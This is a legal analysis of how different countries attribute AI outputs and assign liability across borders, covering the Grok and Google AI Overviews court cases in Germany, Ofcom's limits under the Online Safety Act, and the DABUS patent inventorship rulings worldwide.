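# How countries define AI agency differently, and who answers when an AI acts across borders

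## What it means for the law to treat an AI as acting

In law, AI agency is the status that a legal rule gives to what an AI does. A rule can treat the AI's output as the product of a tool, attribute it to a person as that person's own act, or accept it as the act of an AI that itself holds a legal role, such as inventor. Countries choose differently, and AI services reach users in many countries, so the same output can have one status where the company has its office and another where the harm occurs.

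On 6 August 2025, an AI system posting as @grok on the social network X replied to a German user with a list of organisations that, according to the post, depended on state money. The list included Campact, a German campaigning association that denies taking any. Campact took xAI, the American company behind Grok, to court in Germany. On 23 September, Hamburg's regional court barred xAI from spreading the claim, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court held that xAI, as operator of the account, is responsible for what the AI writes there.

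### Three questions about an AI

The Hamburg judges had to decide whose statement the post was, but not whether any special AI law covered Grok or whether Grok itself could be the author of a statement. These are separate questions: whether a rule covers the AI, whether the AI can hold the role the rule describes, and whose act it is when the AI does something. Answering one seldom settles the others.

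A statute's wording can cover one version of an AI product and not another. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X because people were using the Grok account there to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Grok also exists as a standalone chatbot. Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act applies to services on which users share content with each other, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the web and with no way to pass it to the chatbot's other users, generally falls outside the Act. If the picture is pornographic, the Act does apply, but it requires only an age check. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images.

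Parliament has since moved to change this. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that the illegal-content rules were set to extend to AI chatbots. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expected the government to extend them through secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act.

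When a statute does not cover an AI, the people behind it may still be liable under another rule. Two Munich publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, linked them to scams. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, found that the General Data Protection Regulation did not help the publishers because it protects only human beings. The EU AI Act, to the extent that it was in force, only let them complain to a market surveillance authority. The court still ruled against Google on most points, under general provisions of the German Civil Code.

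Whether an AI can hold a legal role is a narrower question, which arises only where a rule reserves something for a particular role, such as inventor, author or contracting party. The best-known dispute is over DABUS, an AI system named as inventor on patent applications in several countries. A patent office that refuses to accept a machine as inventor has not yet decided whether the human behind the machine can be named instead, or who pays if the invention injures someone.

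Lawyers decide whose act it is by attribution, a legal rule that treats an act or its result as that of a particular person. The Munich judgment is an example. A user typed a publisher's name, accepted the word for "scam" that Google's autocomplete suggested, and got a summary that opened with "Ja" and listed typical methods of the supposed fraud and steps for victims to take. Google argued that it only displayed other people's content. Under German case law, search engines are responsible for ordinary results only once somebody has pointed out an obvious violation, and Google wanted the same rule applied to the summary.

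The judges rejected it because the summary had its own wording and structure, and the accusation rested on a connection between the publishers and a dubious firm that none of the linked pages made. They treated the statement as Google's own, since Google had chosen to offer the AI and nobody else had influence over its algorithms. The Hamburg court had reached the same conclusion more directly, holding that xAI made the posts its own by presenting them on its account. Both decisions came from first-instance courts in fast-track proceedings, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google said it would appeal, so German law on this point may yet change.

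### Persons, fault and strict liability

An act has to be attributed to a legal person, meaning a human being, company or other body that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes persons whom the law recognises, such as human beings, who exist whether or not a registry records them, from persons whom the law constitutes, such as companies. Because the law creates companies, a court can dissolve one or look behind it to the people involved. On this account, when legislators give a river legal personality, the person is a group of humans with duties concerning the river, not the water. Suing a thing does not make it a person either. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the casks were the nominal defendant, but the court decided who was entitled to them.

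According to the same survey, AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter, and Utah has even legislated on the point. The South African patent that lists the AI system DABUS as inventor is in some tension with that claim. When an object causes harm, the law normally traces the harm to a person, such as the owner of a dog or the maker of a faulty machine. If the harm can't be traced to anyone, lawyers call it an act of God and the victim bears the loss.

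To hold a person liable, the law must trace the harm to them and have a ground for making them pay. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove carelessness or intent. Strict liability requires compensation without such proof, and legislators tend to use it where a risky activity or a complicated product would make fault very hard to show. In *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, the law firm Clifford Chance notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software and AI. The claimant must still show a defect, so the firm sees a gap in the European scheme where an AI agent with no defect acts independently and causes harm.

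The Munich order also needed no proof of fault, but it is not strict liability in this sense because it requires Google to stop, not to pay damages. To win damages under the same article of the Civil Code, the publishers would have to show intent or negligence.

Employers answer for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but Clifford Chance argues that this vicarious liability doesn't carry over to autonomous AI, because it presupposes a human wrongdoer and there may be none. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it rules out only one route to liability, and the essay moves rather quickly from there to the law struggling to hold anyone liable. The German judges treated the text as the company's own statement, so they didn't have to ask who inside the company had done wrong. Alexander and colleagues take a position somewhere in between. They think existing tools such as strict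 and shared liability may well be adequate for today's systems, but that this has to be checked case by case.

### Why the answers stop at the border

A state can make and enforce rules only where it has authority, which for most purposes means its own territory. A patent, for example, lets its holder stop others from making or selling an invention only in the territory of the state that granted it. Under the Paris Convention, the main treaty in the field, patents that different countries grant for the same invention are independent of each other. Two patent offices can disagree about DABUS without contradicting each other in law, because each decides only for its own territory.

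Statutes are less strictly territorial. A British statute can bind a company in California if the company serves people in Britain. Ofcom said in its announcement about X that a firm in any industry must obey British law if it serves British users, but that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to hide anything from users abroad. In its defence in Munich, Google similarly asked the court to limit any order to Germany.

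Courts also look for a link with their own country before they take a case. The post about Campact was in German, appeared under a German user's post, addressed German readers and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, notes that the judges did not rely on the mere fact that people in Germany can open X and use Grok. The Hamburg court might well have declined a case about an English post on an American charity. A court that takes a case must still choose which country's law to apply, and that choice depends on the legal category it assigns to the claim.

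A regulator that fines a foreign provider must then collect the money. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports that as of October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than two per cent of the money. Most of the services were small and based abroad. Where a company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom must find assets or individuals elsewhere and hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places whose company registers ask for little information. Ofcom can ask a court to cut a service off from British users, but not solely for failing to pay a fine, so a site that blocks British visitors after being fined can leave the fine unpaid.

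### What counts as an accountability gap

An accountability gap is a harm for which no person is responsible under any law that could apply, though someone would be if a human had done the same act. The test is demanding because a claimant who loses in one country has not found a gap if a court elsewhere would have taken the case, or if another country's law would have made someone responsible. Harms that no one would be responsible for even if a human had caused them are not gaps either.

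The Munich judges gave as a reason for not limiting Google's duty to obvious violations that the limit would create something very close to a gap. The publishers could not sue the websites behind the summary, because those websites never made the accusation. They also could not make Google act on a falsehood that came to light only after a careful check. A human journalist who wrote the same summary would have had to answer for it, so for these subtler falsehoods the case would have met the definition of a gap. The gap would have been purely German, because it would have come from an attribution rule that courts devised for ordinary search results, not from any border.

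Several other situations are called gaps but only look like them. In one, two countries' laws hold different people or companies responsible. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to request its creation, so the person who typed the prompt can be guilty. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that India's government served a formal notice on X over the same wave of Grok images. A victim with a claim in both countries has more than one party to pursue, but those parties may blame each other, and it can be hard to say how much of the liability each should bear.

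Philosophers call the general form of this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) illustrates it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not put a warning light where the captain could see it. Although there was much blame to assign, dividing it was difficult.

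It is a different problem when someone is responsible but nobody can reach them. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum dropped by someone who deserves blame but is long gone. The nine providers that have not paid Ofcom are a similar case, except that Ofcom knows whom it has fined. The distinction may seem academic to a victim who never receives any money, but it changes the remedy. Collecting unpaid fines requires better cooperation between courts and registries, and redefining "AI system" would not help.

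The remaining case that can look like a gap in the law is an ordinary difference in policy. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the images, French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and the British regulator found that its Act did not reach part of the product. These countries disagree about how much to forbid, but that need not leave a gap if each country's law treats the human and the machine alike. Until 6 February, British criminal law punished sharing an intimate image without consent but had no general offence of creating one of an adult. Someone who made such a picture in ordinary editing software and kept it was in the same position as someone who asked a chatbot for it. Parliament evidently thought the law too lenient, but the law was equally lenient whether a human or a machine made the picture.

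The older phrase "responsibility gap" has a different meaning. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are rightly responsible only for what they control, and that the makers and operators of machines that keep learning after delivery no longer have enough control. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that learns from its own camera which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars. On this view, nobody can justly be blamed.

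The argument does not depend on borders and would hold for one company in one country. Lauwaert and Oimann deny that autonomous machines necessarily produce such a gap, and they take it to concern moral responsibility, whereas Matthias mostly does not separate moral from legal responsibility. The law can differ from morality here, because strict liability makes a dog's owner pay even if the owner could not have foreseen the bite. The Munich judges relied on control, but in a looser sense than Matthias had in mind. They held that Google chose to offer the AI, could shape its algorithms and could have compared the summary with its sources, and that it did not matter whether anyone had foreseen the particular sentence. Conversely, an accountability gap could arise with a wholly predictable program if the definitions on both sides of a border left out the person who ran it.

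## Can a machine be an inventor? The DABUS decisions

A patent application usually names an applicant, the person or company that will own the patent, and an inventor, whoever came up with the product or process. They are often different because most inventors are employees whose employers apply for the patent. Campaigners have tried harder to get AI recognised as an inventor than to win it any other legal role. Stephen Thaler, who runs the American company Imagination Engines, applied for patents on two products and named his machine, DABUS, as the inventor. South Africa granted him a patent. Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Patent Office (EPO) refused, although Thaler won the first round in court in Australia.

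### The machine and its two inventions

DABUS is short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". Justice Beach gave the fullest account among the rulings of how it works, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021). DABUS consists of artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections.

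Thaler's earlier machines paired two networks. Random disturbances to the connections in one network made it produce new combinations of what it had learned. The other rated those combinations for novelty or usefulness and adjusted the disturbances to strengthen the best. DABUS has many more networks, each holding a concept in words or pictures. One might learn "money" together with "currency", "bill" and "capital". The disturbances make the networks link into chains that represent compound ideas. Some networks, which Thaler calls hot buttons, represent outcomes the system treats as important from the start, such as pleasure. When a new chain includes a hot button, the disturbances weaken and the chain remains as a memory, which another network can describe in ordinary language. In the early stages, people fed in the concepts and approved or rejected the output. Later they let the machine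 run freely.

Thaler says that this process produced the two inventions without him. In a statement quoted in the EPO appeal board's decision *T 0528/25* (2026), he says that DABUS had only general training, that nobody built it to solve a particular problem or gave it special data, and that the machine itself identified the results as new and important. In an interview for *DABUS*, a 2021 trade-press report by Managing IP, he also called the machine sentient.

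The courts took most of this on trust. Justice Beach accepted the technical description for the purposes of the case, though he would have called DABUS only semi-autonomous. The judges who reversed him, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), remarked that much of the description had never been in evidence. In Britain, the patent office had no power to question Thaler's factual claims, and according to the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), nobody investigated whether DABUS really produced the inventions. The rulings therefore decide only whether the law would call a machine the inventor if it had devised something entirely on its own.

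One of the inventions is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, a pattern of bumps and hollows that recurs at different scales. Every hollow on one face is a bulge on the other. These containers lock together, are easier to grip and let heat through more easily. The other invention is an emergency signalling light. It flashes about four times a second in an irregular, fractal rhythm, which is supposed to catch the attention of people or machines even when other lights could distract them.

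Thaler named DABUS as a deliberate test, working with a group of patent lawyers led by Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey. *Patent*, the Artificial Inventor Project's own account, explains that they filed in Britain first, in October and November 2018, because the British office can examine whether an invention is new and inventive before it considers who made it. The group reports that both applications passed that preliminary examination. In July 2019 Thaler filed forms naming DABUS as the inventor. That September he combined the two inventions in one application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant make a single international filing and then pursue it country by country. The case eventually reached 18 jurisdictions.

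He could have avoided all this by naming himself as the inventor, since patent offices seldom check who really invented something. The group says he chose to be honest because a false statement about inventorship can be a crime in countries such as the United States, and because taking credit for a machine's work is unfair to people who do their own inventing. They argued that DABUS should be the inventor and Thaler the owner, and never asked for the machine to own anything.

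### South Africa

South Africa granted the DABUS patent without issuing a judgment. The country's Companies and Intellectual Property Commission published the patent on 28 July 2021, with DABUS as inventor and Thaler as owner. Managing IP explained that the office does not examine whether an invention is new or inventive. Applicants complete the paperwork, and anyone who doubts the invention can object after the grant. The Artificial Inventor Project fairly points out that the office does check formalities, including the naming of an inventor. But officials don't have to give reasons for accepting a form, and no opposing party argued that a machine could not be an inventor.

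### Australia

Australia's Patents Act 1990 does not define "inventor". Section 15(1) restricts patents to a person who (a) is the inventor, (b) would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them once it was granted, (c) derives title to the invention from the inventor or from someone in category (b), or (d) is the legal representative of a dead person in one of those categories. A separate regulation requires people who apply through the Patent Cooperation Treaty to name the inventor.

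In February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that Thaler had not done so and that his application had lapsed. He was open to the idea that the everyday meaning of "inventor" might one day include machines. But he concluded that section 15(1) could not be applied to a machine inventor, because a machine can't own an invention or pass it on, and he could find nobody who would qualify for the patent.

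Justice Beach overturned that decision on 30 July 2021, two days after South Africa published its patent. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for the person or thing that does what the verb describes. A dishwasher can be a person or an appliance, and "computer" once meant someone employed to do calculations but now nearly always means a machine. If a machine does the inventing, the ordinary word for it is "inventor". He thought that the Deputy Commissioner had confused the question of who can own a patent with the question of who can invent. An owner must be a legal person, but it doesn't follow that an inventor must be one too. Beach did not grant the patent. He sent the application back for the office to process and observed that Thaler could in principle qualify under category (c) and possibly (b).

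The Commissioner of Patents appealed, and on 13 April 2022 a five-judge Full Federal Court reversed him. The judges read the other categories in section 15(1) as depending on category (a), "a person who is the inventor", and held that this person must be human. Someone in category (b) must be entitled to an assignment, and the first assignment has to come from the inventor. Category (c) also uses the word "inventor", and the judges doubted that Parliament had meant something different by it there. Every category therefore depends on a human inventor, and an application that names none can't succeed.

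On 11 November 2022, the High Court of Australia refused Thaler's request for a further appeal, which left the Federal Court of Australia's ruling in place. Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* described the refusal as the end of the application.

### The United Kingdom

The British statute is more explicit. Section 7 of the Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. It allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone with a better claim under a law or an earlier agreement (typically an employer), or to a successor in title who has taken over the rights of either, "and to no other person". Under section 13, an applicant who is not the inventor must, within sixteen months, file a statement identifying the person or persons the applicant believes to be the inventor and indicating how the applicant came by the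 right to the patent. Otherwise, the office treats the application as withdrawn.

Thaler's statement named DABUS as the inventor and gave his ownership of DABUS as the source of his right. The patent office's hearing officer found both parts defective in December 2019, and Mr Justice Marcus Smith dismissed an appeal in the High Court in September 2020. A year later the Court of Appeal dismissed a further appeal by two votes to one.

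The dissenting judge, Lord Justice Birss, agreed with the other judges that a machine is not a person and so cannot be an inventor, but disagreed about the office's powers. Under section 13, applicants state whom they believe to be the inventor, and Thaler honestly believed that DABUS had devised the inventions. In Birss's view, the office could not reject an honest statement because it was wrong in law, and did not have to be satisfied that the applicant's claim to the patent was sound. He would have let the applications proceed and saw no obstacle to Thaler receiving the patents. That would have brought Britain close to the South African result, but through a reasoned judgment and without accepting that a machine can be an inventor.

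All five judges of the UK Supreme Court rejected that view on 20 December 2023. Lord Kitchin, who wrote for them, accepted much of it, agreeing that the office should not investigate genuine and plausible statements and that an applicant should not lose a patent over an honest mistake about who invented something. But Thaler had made no mistake of fact. He knew exactly how, on his own account, the inventions came about, and he chose to name something that could not legally be an inventor. He also asserted that he owned the machine, but the office could see that this gave him no right to a patent even if it was true. Lord Kitchin compared the case to that of Nippon Piston Ring, a Japanese company that was plainly not the inventor and had not indicated how it acquired its title.

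He also said the court was not deciding whether the law should allow patents on things that machines devise by themselves, or widen the meaning of "inventor", because those are questions of policy. The court also did not decide whether Thaler was the inventor and DABUS his tool, since Thaler had never argued this in the litigation. If he had, the outcome "might well have been different".

### The European Patent Office

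The EPO grants patents under the European Patent Convention, a treaty separate from EU law. Its members include non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland. So a ruling by the EPO's boards of appeal, which act as its internal courts, does not show how EU law treats AI.

Under Article 81 of the Convention, an application must designate the inventor and, if the applicant is someone else, state where the applicant's right to the patent comes from. Article 60(1) gives that right to the inventor or their successor in title. Thaler first declared that he had acquired the right as DABUS's employer, then nine days later corrected this to successor in title. The office refused both applications in January 2020. Its Legal Board of Appeal upheld the refusals on 21 December 2021, in the EPO's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021) for the container and the EPO's *J 0009/20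 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021) for the light.

Thaler's main request was for the board to accept DABUS as the designated inventor. The board held that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity, based on the ordinary meaning of the word and the purpose of the rules. The rules give the inventor a right to the patent, a right to be mentioned in it, and help with any claim to compensation under national law, none of which a machine can use.

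Thaler's fallback request named no inventor. The EPO's board accepted as arguable that the duty to designate an inventor does not apply when no human inventor exists, since the duty is for the inventor's benefit. But Thaler still had to explain where his own right to the patent came from, and owning a machine does not make someone an inventor's successor. The board rejected the request on that ground alone.

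The board thought that nothing in the Convention's test of patentability depends on how an invention came about. An AI's invention might therefore be patentable even though no person had a right to the patent. The board left that problem to the states that could amend the treaty. It doubted that the problem was pressing, because it knew of no case law that would stop the owner or user of such a machine from naming themselves as the inventor. Another EPO board confirmed in February 2026 that a machine cannot be the inventor.

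### The argument for machine inventorship

In every country, Thaler had to establish that a machine can be an inventor under the existing statute and that the machine's owner is entitled to the patent. To support the first claim, he also argued that patents exist to reward the disclosure of new things and that it should not matter what produced them.

Justice Beach's reading of the statute began with the fact that no provision of the Australian Act expressly rules out a machine as inventor. He added that most of patent law is not concerned with inventors. To decide whether an invention is inventive enough, a court asks whether it would have been obvious to an imaginary skilled person, regardless of how the real inventor arrived at it. Australian courts had also let the meaning of "manner of manufacture", the seventeenth-century phrase that marks out what can be patented, widen as technology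 changed. Beach saw no sense in allowing this while keeping a fixed meaning for "inventor", which comes from the same Act of 1624.

The courts answered that the word "inventor" also determines where ownership starts. The UK Supreme Court relied on the definition in section 7 and the phrase "person or persons" in section 13. It also cited a provision that protects inventors whose work is leaked in breach of confidence, which assumes that an inventor can confide in people. The Full Federal Court had no definition and relied more on history. Since 1624 the law had treated a patent as a reward for the ingenuity of the "true and first inventor", and earlier judgments spoke of inventors as people.

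The Full Court had the stronger argument on the wording of the Act. Beach was right that owning and inventing are different things, but section 15(1) links them, and Thaler needed that link to get a patent. The older cases support the Full Court less strongly. Their judges had dealt only with human inventors, so they would have written about people whether or not the law required it, and the Full Court itself conceded that those cases did not settle the point.

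The argument from reward is that, without patents, owners of inventive machines might keep the results secret and the public would learn nothing. The Artificial Inventor Project gives the example of medicines, where most of the cost lies in clinical testing, so a company needs a patent however it found the drug. The stated object of Australia's Act is economic wellbeing through technological innovation, and Justice Beach thought that recognising machine inventors would serve it. He borrowed an illustration from Abbott's academic work, in which someone tells an AI to design a phone battery that lasts twice as long and it returns a complete design. If the law insists on a human inventor and accepts whoever first sees the value of the result, the inventor might be an intern or a visitor to the house.

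Beach also considered an example from the legal scholar Erica Fraser, similar to the Mars vehicle in Matthias's essay on responsibility. A spacecraft too far from Earth to get help in time loses its radio link, designs a new kind of antenna and prints it on board. It is hard to say which human invented the antenna.

None of the appeal judges denied that such cases raise a real question, but they thought legislators should answer it. The Full Federal Court warned against choosing an attractive policy, attributing it to Parliament and then interpreting the statute to fit it. It listed choices a legislature would face, such as whether the patent should go to the owner of the computer, the developer of the software, the holder of the copyright in the code or the person who supplied the data. The test of obviousness might also need to change, since it depends on what a skilled human would find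 obvious. The EPO's board found no basis in the Convention for the claim that the public has a right to know how an invention came about. The Convention lets inventors ask the office to leave their names out, and the board noted that Thaler was free to describe DABUS's part in the text of the application.

The Full Court's reply to the argument from reward was more damaging. Beach had assumed that if DABUS was not the inventor, nobody was, and the invention would go unprotected. But the parties had only agreed that Thaler was not the inventor. Whether a person counts as an inventor is a question of law, and nobody had explored what followed from the fact that he owned the code and the computer and paid to keep the machine running. If a human qualifies in nearly every real case, refusing to recognise machines leaves few inventions unprotected. The argument would then apply only to cases like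 the spacecraft, and no such case has yet come before the courts.

Thaler's remaining claim was that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. He relied on accession, the old rule that the owner of a cow also owns its calf. The Artificial Inventor Project applies the same rule to paintings made by a 3D printer and bitcoin mined by a computer. Justice Beach accepted the analogy for a practical reason. If a thief stole and patented one of DABUS's inventions, Thaler could surely demand that the thief hand over the patent.

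The Deputy Commissioner had already pointed out that a grower owns a tree's fruit from the beginning and does not acquire title to it from the tree. So even if accession did apply to inventions, it would not show that Thaler had derived his title from the inventor, as category (c) requires. Beach replied that to "derive" something can mean simply to get it from a source, which need never have owned it. The Full Federal Court did not decide whether Thaler owned DABUS's output, because without a human inventor the answer would have made no difference.

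The UK Supreme Court did decide the point, and ruled against Thaler. Accession concerns tangible property that comes from other tangible property, whereas DABUS's output consisted of concepts. Lord Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for extending the rule to them. He gave little further explanation, and the bitcoin example suggests that the line between tangible and intangible is less tidy than he made it sound. A better reason is that only one farmer can have the calf, while any number of people can have the same idea, and a patent is a right to stop the others from using it. A rule about who gets the calf does not settle who should have that right. The British ruling did not depend on accession, however, because the lack of an inventor was enough to defeat the applications.

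### Other refusals, and the weight of the South African grant

Most rulings elsewhere went the same way. The table shows the refusals and their status on 6 March 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. The dates of some court rulings come from the EPO's February 2026 decision.

| Country | Refusal | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Circuit appeals court, August 2022: an inventor is an "individual", meaning a human being | Final; the Supreme Court declined the case in April 2023 |
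| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, January 2025 | Final |
| Israel and Taiwan | Application refused | Final |
| Saudi Arabia | Application refused after first passing the formalities check | Final |
| New Zealand | High Court, March 2023 | Thaler has leave to appeal |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court, May 2024 | Appeal pending |
| Canada, China and Brazil | Patent offices | Appeals pending |

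India and Singapore had not yet decided. Germany and Switzerland accepted applications only with Thaler himself as the inventor, which is a different question.

South Africa appears to disagree with the rest of this list because it granted Thaler a patent, but the grant alone does not show whether its officials decided to accept a machine as the inventor or only checked that the inventor's box was filled in. The usual explanation, that South Africa does not examine patents, is less complete than it seems, because Britain, Australia and the EPO refused Thaler on formalities, without relying on any doubt about the container or the light. Their officials objected to the name in the inventor's box, while the South African officials did not.

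The application passed the formalities check in Saudi Arabia but failed later, so passing such a check settles little. The South African patent has lasted longer, and the Artificial Inventor Project still counted it among its issued patents in March 2026. Its survival is also weak evidence, because a patent can stay on the register whatever its defects if nobody has a commercial reason to challenge it.

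The grant is therefore poor evidence that South African law defines "inventor" more broadly than British or Australian law does. It also does little to weaken the view of Alexander and colleagues that the law treats AI systems as objects. Its practical effect is on people and companies. Thaler has a patent he can assert against a rival container maker in Johannesburg but not in London, and DABUS owns nothing in either place.

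## Naming the human behind the machine

In several countries, Thaler asked the patent office to accept him as the inventor if it would not accept DABUS. But he still maintained that the machine had come up with the invention, and he usually attached a note saying so. Officials and judges therefore faced the separate questions of whether Thaler had done enough to be an inventor and whether his papers clearly named him as one. Most ruled only on the second question. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court examined what he had done and held that it was enough.

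### How much a person must have done

In *DABUS* (2024, X ZB 5/22), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a person who used AI can be the inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall result. The contribution need not be inventive in itself. The judges excluded only contributions that made no real difference to the solution or were made on another person's instructions. They did not weigh the human's share against the machine's, so an applicant who thinks the AI did most of the work can and must still name a person as the inventor.

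The judges did not settle what kind of contribution counts. They listed the contributions scholars had proposed: making, owning or possessing the system; programming or training it in some special way; starting the search; and checking and choosing among the results. They thought they could leave the choice open because, as far as science then knew, no system looked for inventions without any human preparation or influence. But somebody built every machine, so there will always be some human preparation, and that doesn't mean any one person significantly influenced a particular result. Thaler said he had given DABUS only general training. The German court never tested that claim against its standard, because the patent office does not check at the application stage whether the named person really is the inventor.

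In *B-2532/2024* (2025), the judges of the Swiss Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) did look at the facts. They found that scholars disagreed about whom to name as the inventor. Some choose the person who combined the data and designed the way of collecting it, others the user who sets the AI a problem. Most choose whoever sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. The judges found this view understandable, since patent law is concerned with results and people can patent things they discover by accident. They did not think paying for the machine makes anyone an inventor.

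The judges, too, left the exact threshold largely open, but said that someone who contributes at several stages will readily qualify as a co-inventor. Both sides agreed that Thaler had helped to supply DABUS with data and train it. Thaler said that it had then found its solutions without anyone giving it a problem. The patent office replied that this was technically impossible, but could not say what the missing human contribution was. The judges did not resolve this dispute. Thaler had stated in writing that the system turned its chains of concepts into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys", and the judges inferred from this that he had recognised the output as an invention that could be protected. They ordered the office to continue examining the application with Thaler as inventor. Because this was only his third choice, they treated him as having won one sixth of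 the case and ordered him to pay five sixths of the costs.

The inference is rather weak. Sending a text to a lawyer shows that the sender thinks it may be worth something, but Thaler had told other offices that the machine, rather than any person, had identified the invention as new. Both accounts could be true if DABUS identified it first and Thaler agreed later, but then the Swiss standard requires very little of the human. The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), gives a firmer rule than the judgment does, requiring an inventor both to contribute to the AI process and to recognise the invention.

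American law requires more. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which means forming in their own mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention." The idea must be clear enough that carrying it out takes only ordinary skill, and a general goal or a research plan is not enough. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) confirms that this standard applies whether or not anyone used AI. The office's February 2024 guidance had borrowed the test for joint inventors, under which each person must, among other things, have made a significant contribution. The office withdrew that guidance because an AI is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and inventors may take ideas from it as they may from books or colleagues.

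The difficulty arises when the tool produces the whole solution, because a person then first has the complete idea when reading the output. The office does not discuss whether reading counts as conceiving. Its remarks on new plant varieties suggest that reading may not count, because a breeder must have helped to create the plant as well as noticed that it is unique.

American courts do not have to follow the guidance. Judges have not yet ruled on the office's approach, according to an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, summarised in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). The firm suggests that what people typed into the AI will matter. Someone who supplies the genetic data of patients with a particular cancer and asks for genes that meet stated conditions can argue that the machine only carried out instructions. But a person who asks the AI to search all the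 available cancer data for possible therapies would have to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

Abbott's example of a phone battery that an AI designs on request shows how much these standards differ. In Switzerland, the engineer who asked for it has a good chance of being the inventor because she used the system and recognised the result. In Germany, starting the search may be enough. In the United States, a rival could argue that she conceived nothing, since she gave the machine a goal and it produced the solution. English courts have not said whether she would be the inventor.

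### What Thaler wrote on the forms

On 22 December 2023, two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed new papers with the British office and the EPO. He named himself on each form and attached an addendum, headed with a statement that a machine called DABUS had conceived the invention. He wrote that he owned, built, trained and used DABUS but was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". He evidently used the same text for both filings, because the British addendum refers to a "European patent application".

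The table shows how offices and courts responded to the different ways in which he named himself.

| Thaler's name, together with | Germany | Switzerland | England | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a statement that DABUS created or conceived the invention | Refused | Not requested | Refused | Refused |
| a statement that he caused DABUS to conceive it | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | Refused |
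| a statement that he caused DABUS to generate it | Accepted | Not requested | Not requested | Refused |
| nothing else | Not requested | Accepted | Not requested | Too late |

The British papers belonged to a divisional application, which is split off from an earlier one to keep its filing date. The Supreme Court had allowed the office to reject obviously defective statements about inventors. In the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the deputy judge, Michael Tappin KC, held that a statement can be obviously defective even if it names a human. He gave the example of an applicant who lists himself and Dr X as inventors, then explains that Dr X devised the invention and that he is Dr X's employer. Thaler had made a similar mistake by naming himself and then giving DABUS all the credit.

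Thaler replied that his view of the facts had not changed, but his understanding of the law had. The judge pointed out that the Supreme Court had said nothing new about what makes a human being an inventor. Thaler also argued that nobody knew whether it was enough to train or design the system, cause it to produce the invention, own it, or be the first person to appreciate its output. Tappin declined to choose among these and noted that the German, Swiss and American materials came from different legislation. The application's date was a separate problem, because the earlier application had lapsed nearly eleven months before Thaler filed the new one. In November the High Court refused permission to appeal and rejected his new argument that the addendum left room for him as a co-inventor. He could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

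The EPO's board came closer to Thaler's position on the law. In *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (EPO Boards of Appeal, T 0528/25, 5 February 2026), it held that an applicant can in principle name a human as the inventor of something an AI generated. Otherwise these inventions could never receive a European patent, although the rules on patentability do not exclude them. The board also thought that developing an invention with AI always takes some human input, so it should be possible to find a person who helped cause the result. It did not say how much that person must have done. Thaler argued that the EPO's 2021 ruling had already made owning, using and training DABUS enough, but the board treated that ruling only as general guidance.

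The board then refused each version of Thaler's papers that it considered. The addendum of December 2023 contradicted the form, as the English judge had found. In a milder version, Thaler wrote that he had "caused" DABUS "to conceive" the invention, and that DABUS had identified what was new about it. The board replied that whoever conceives an invention is its inventor, and that recognizing what is new is the core of an inventor's work.

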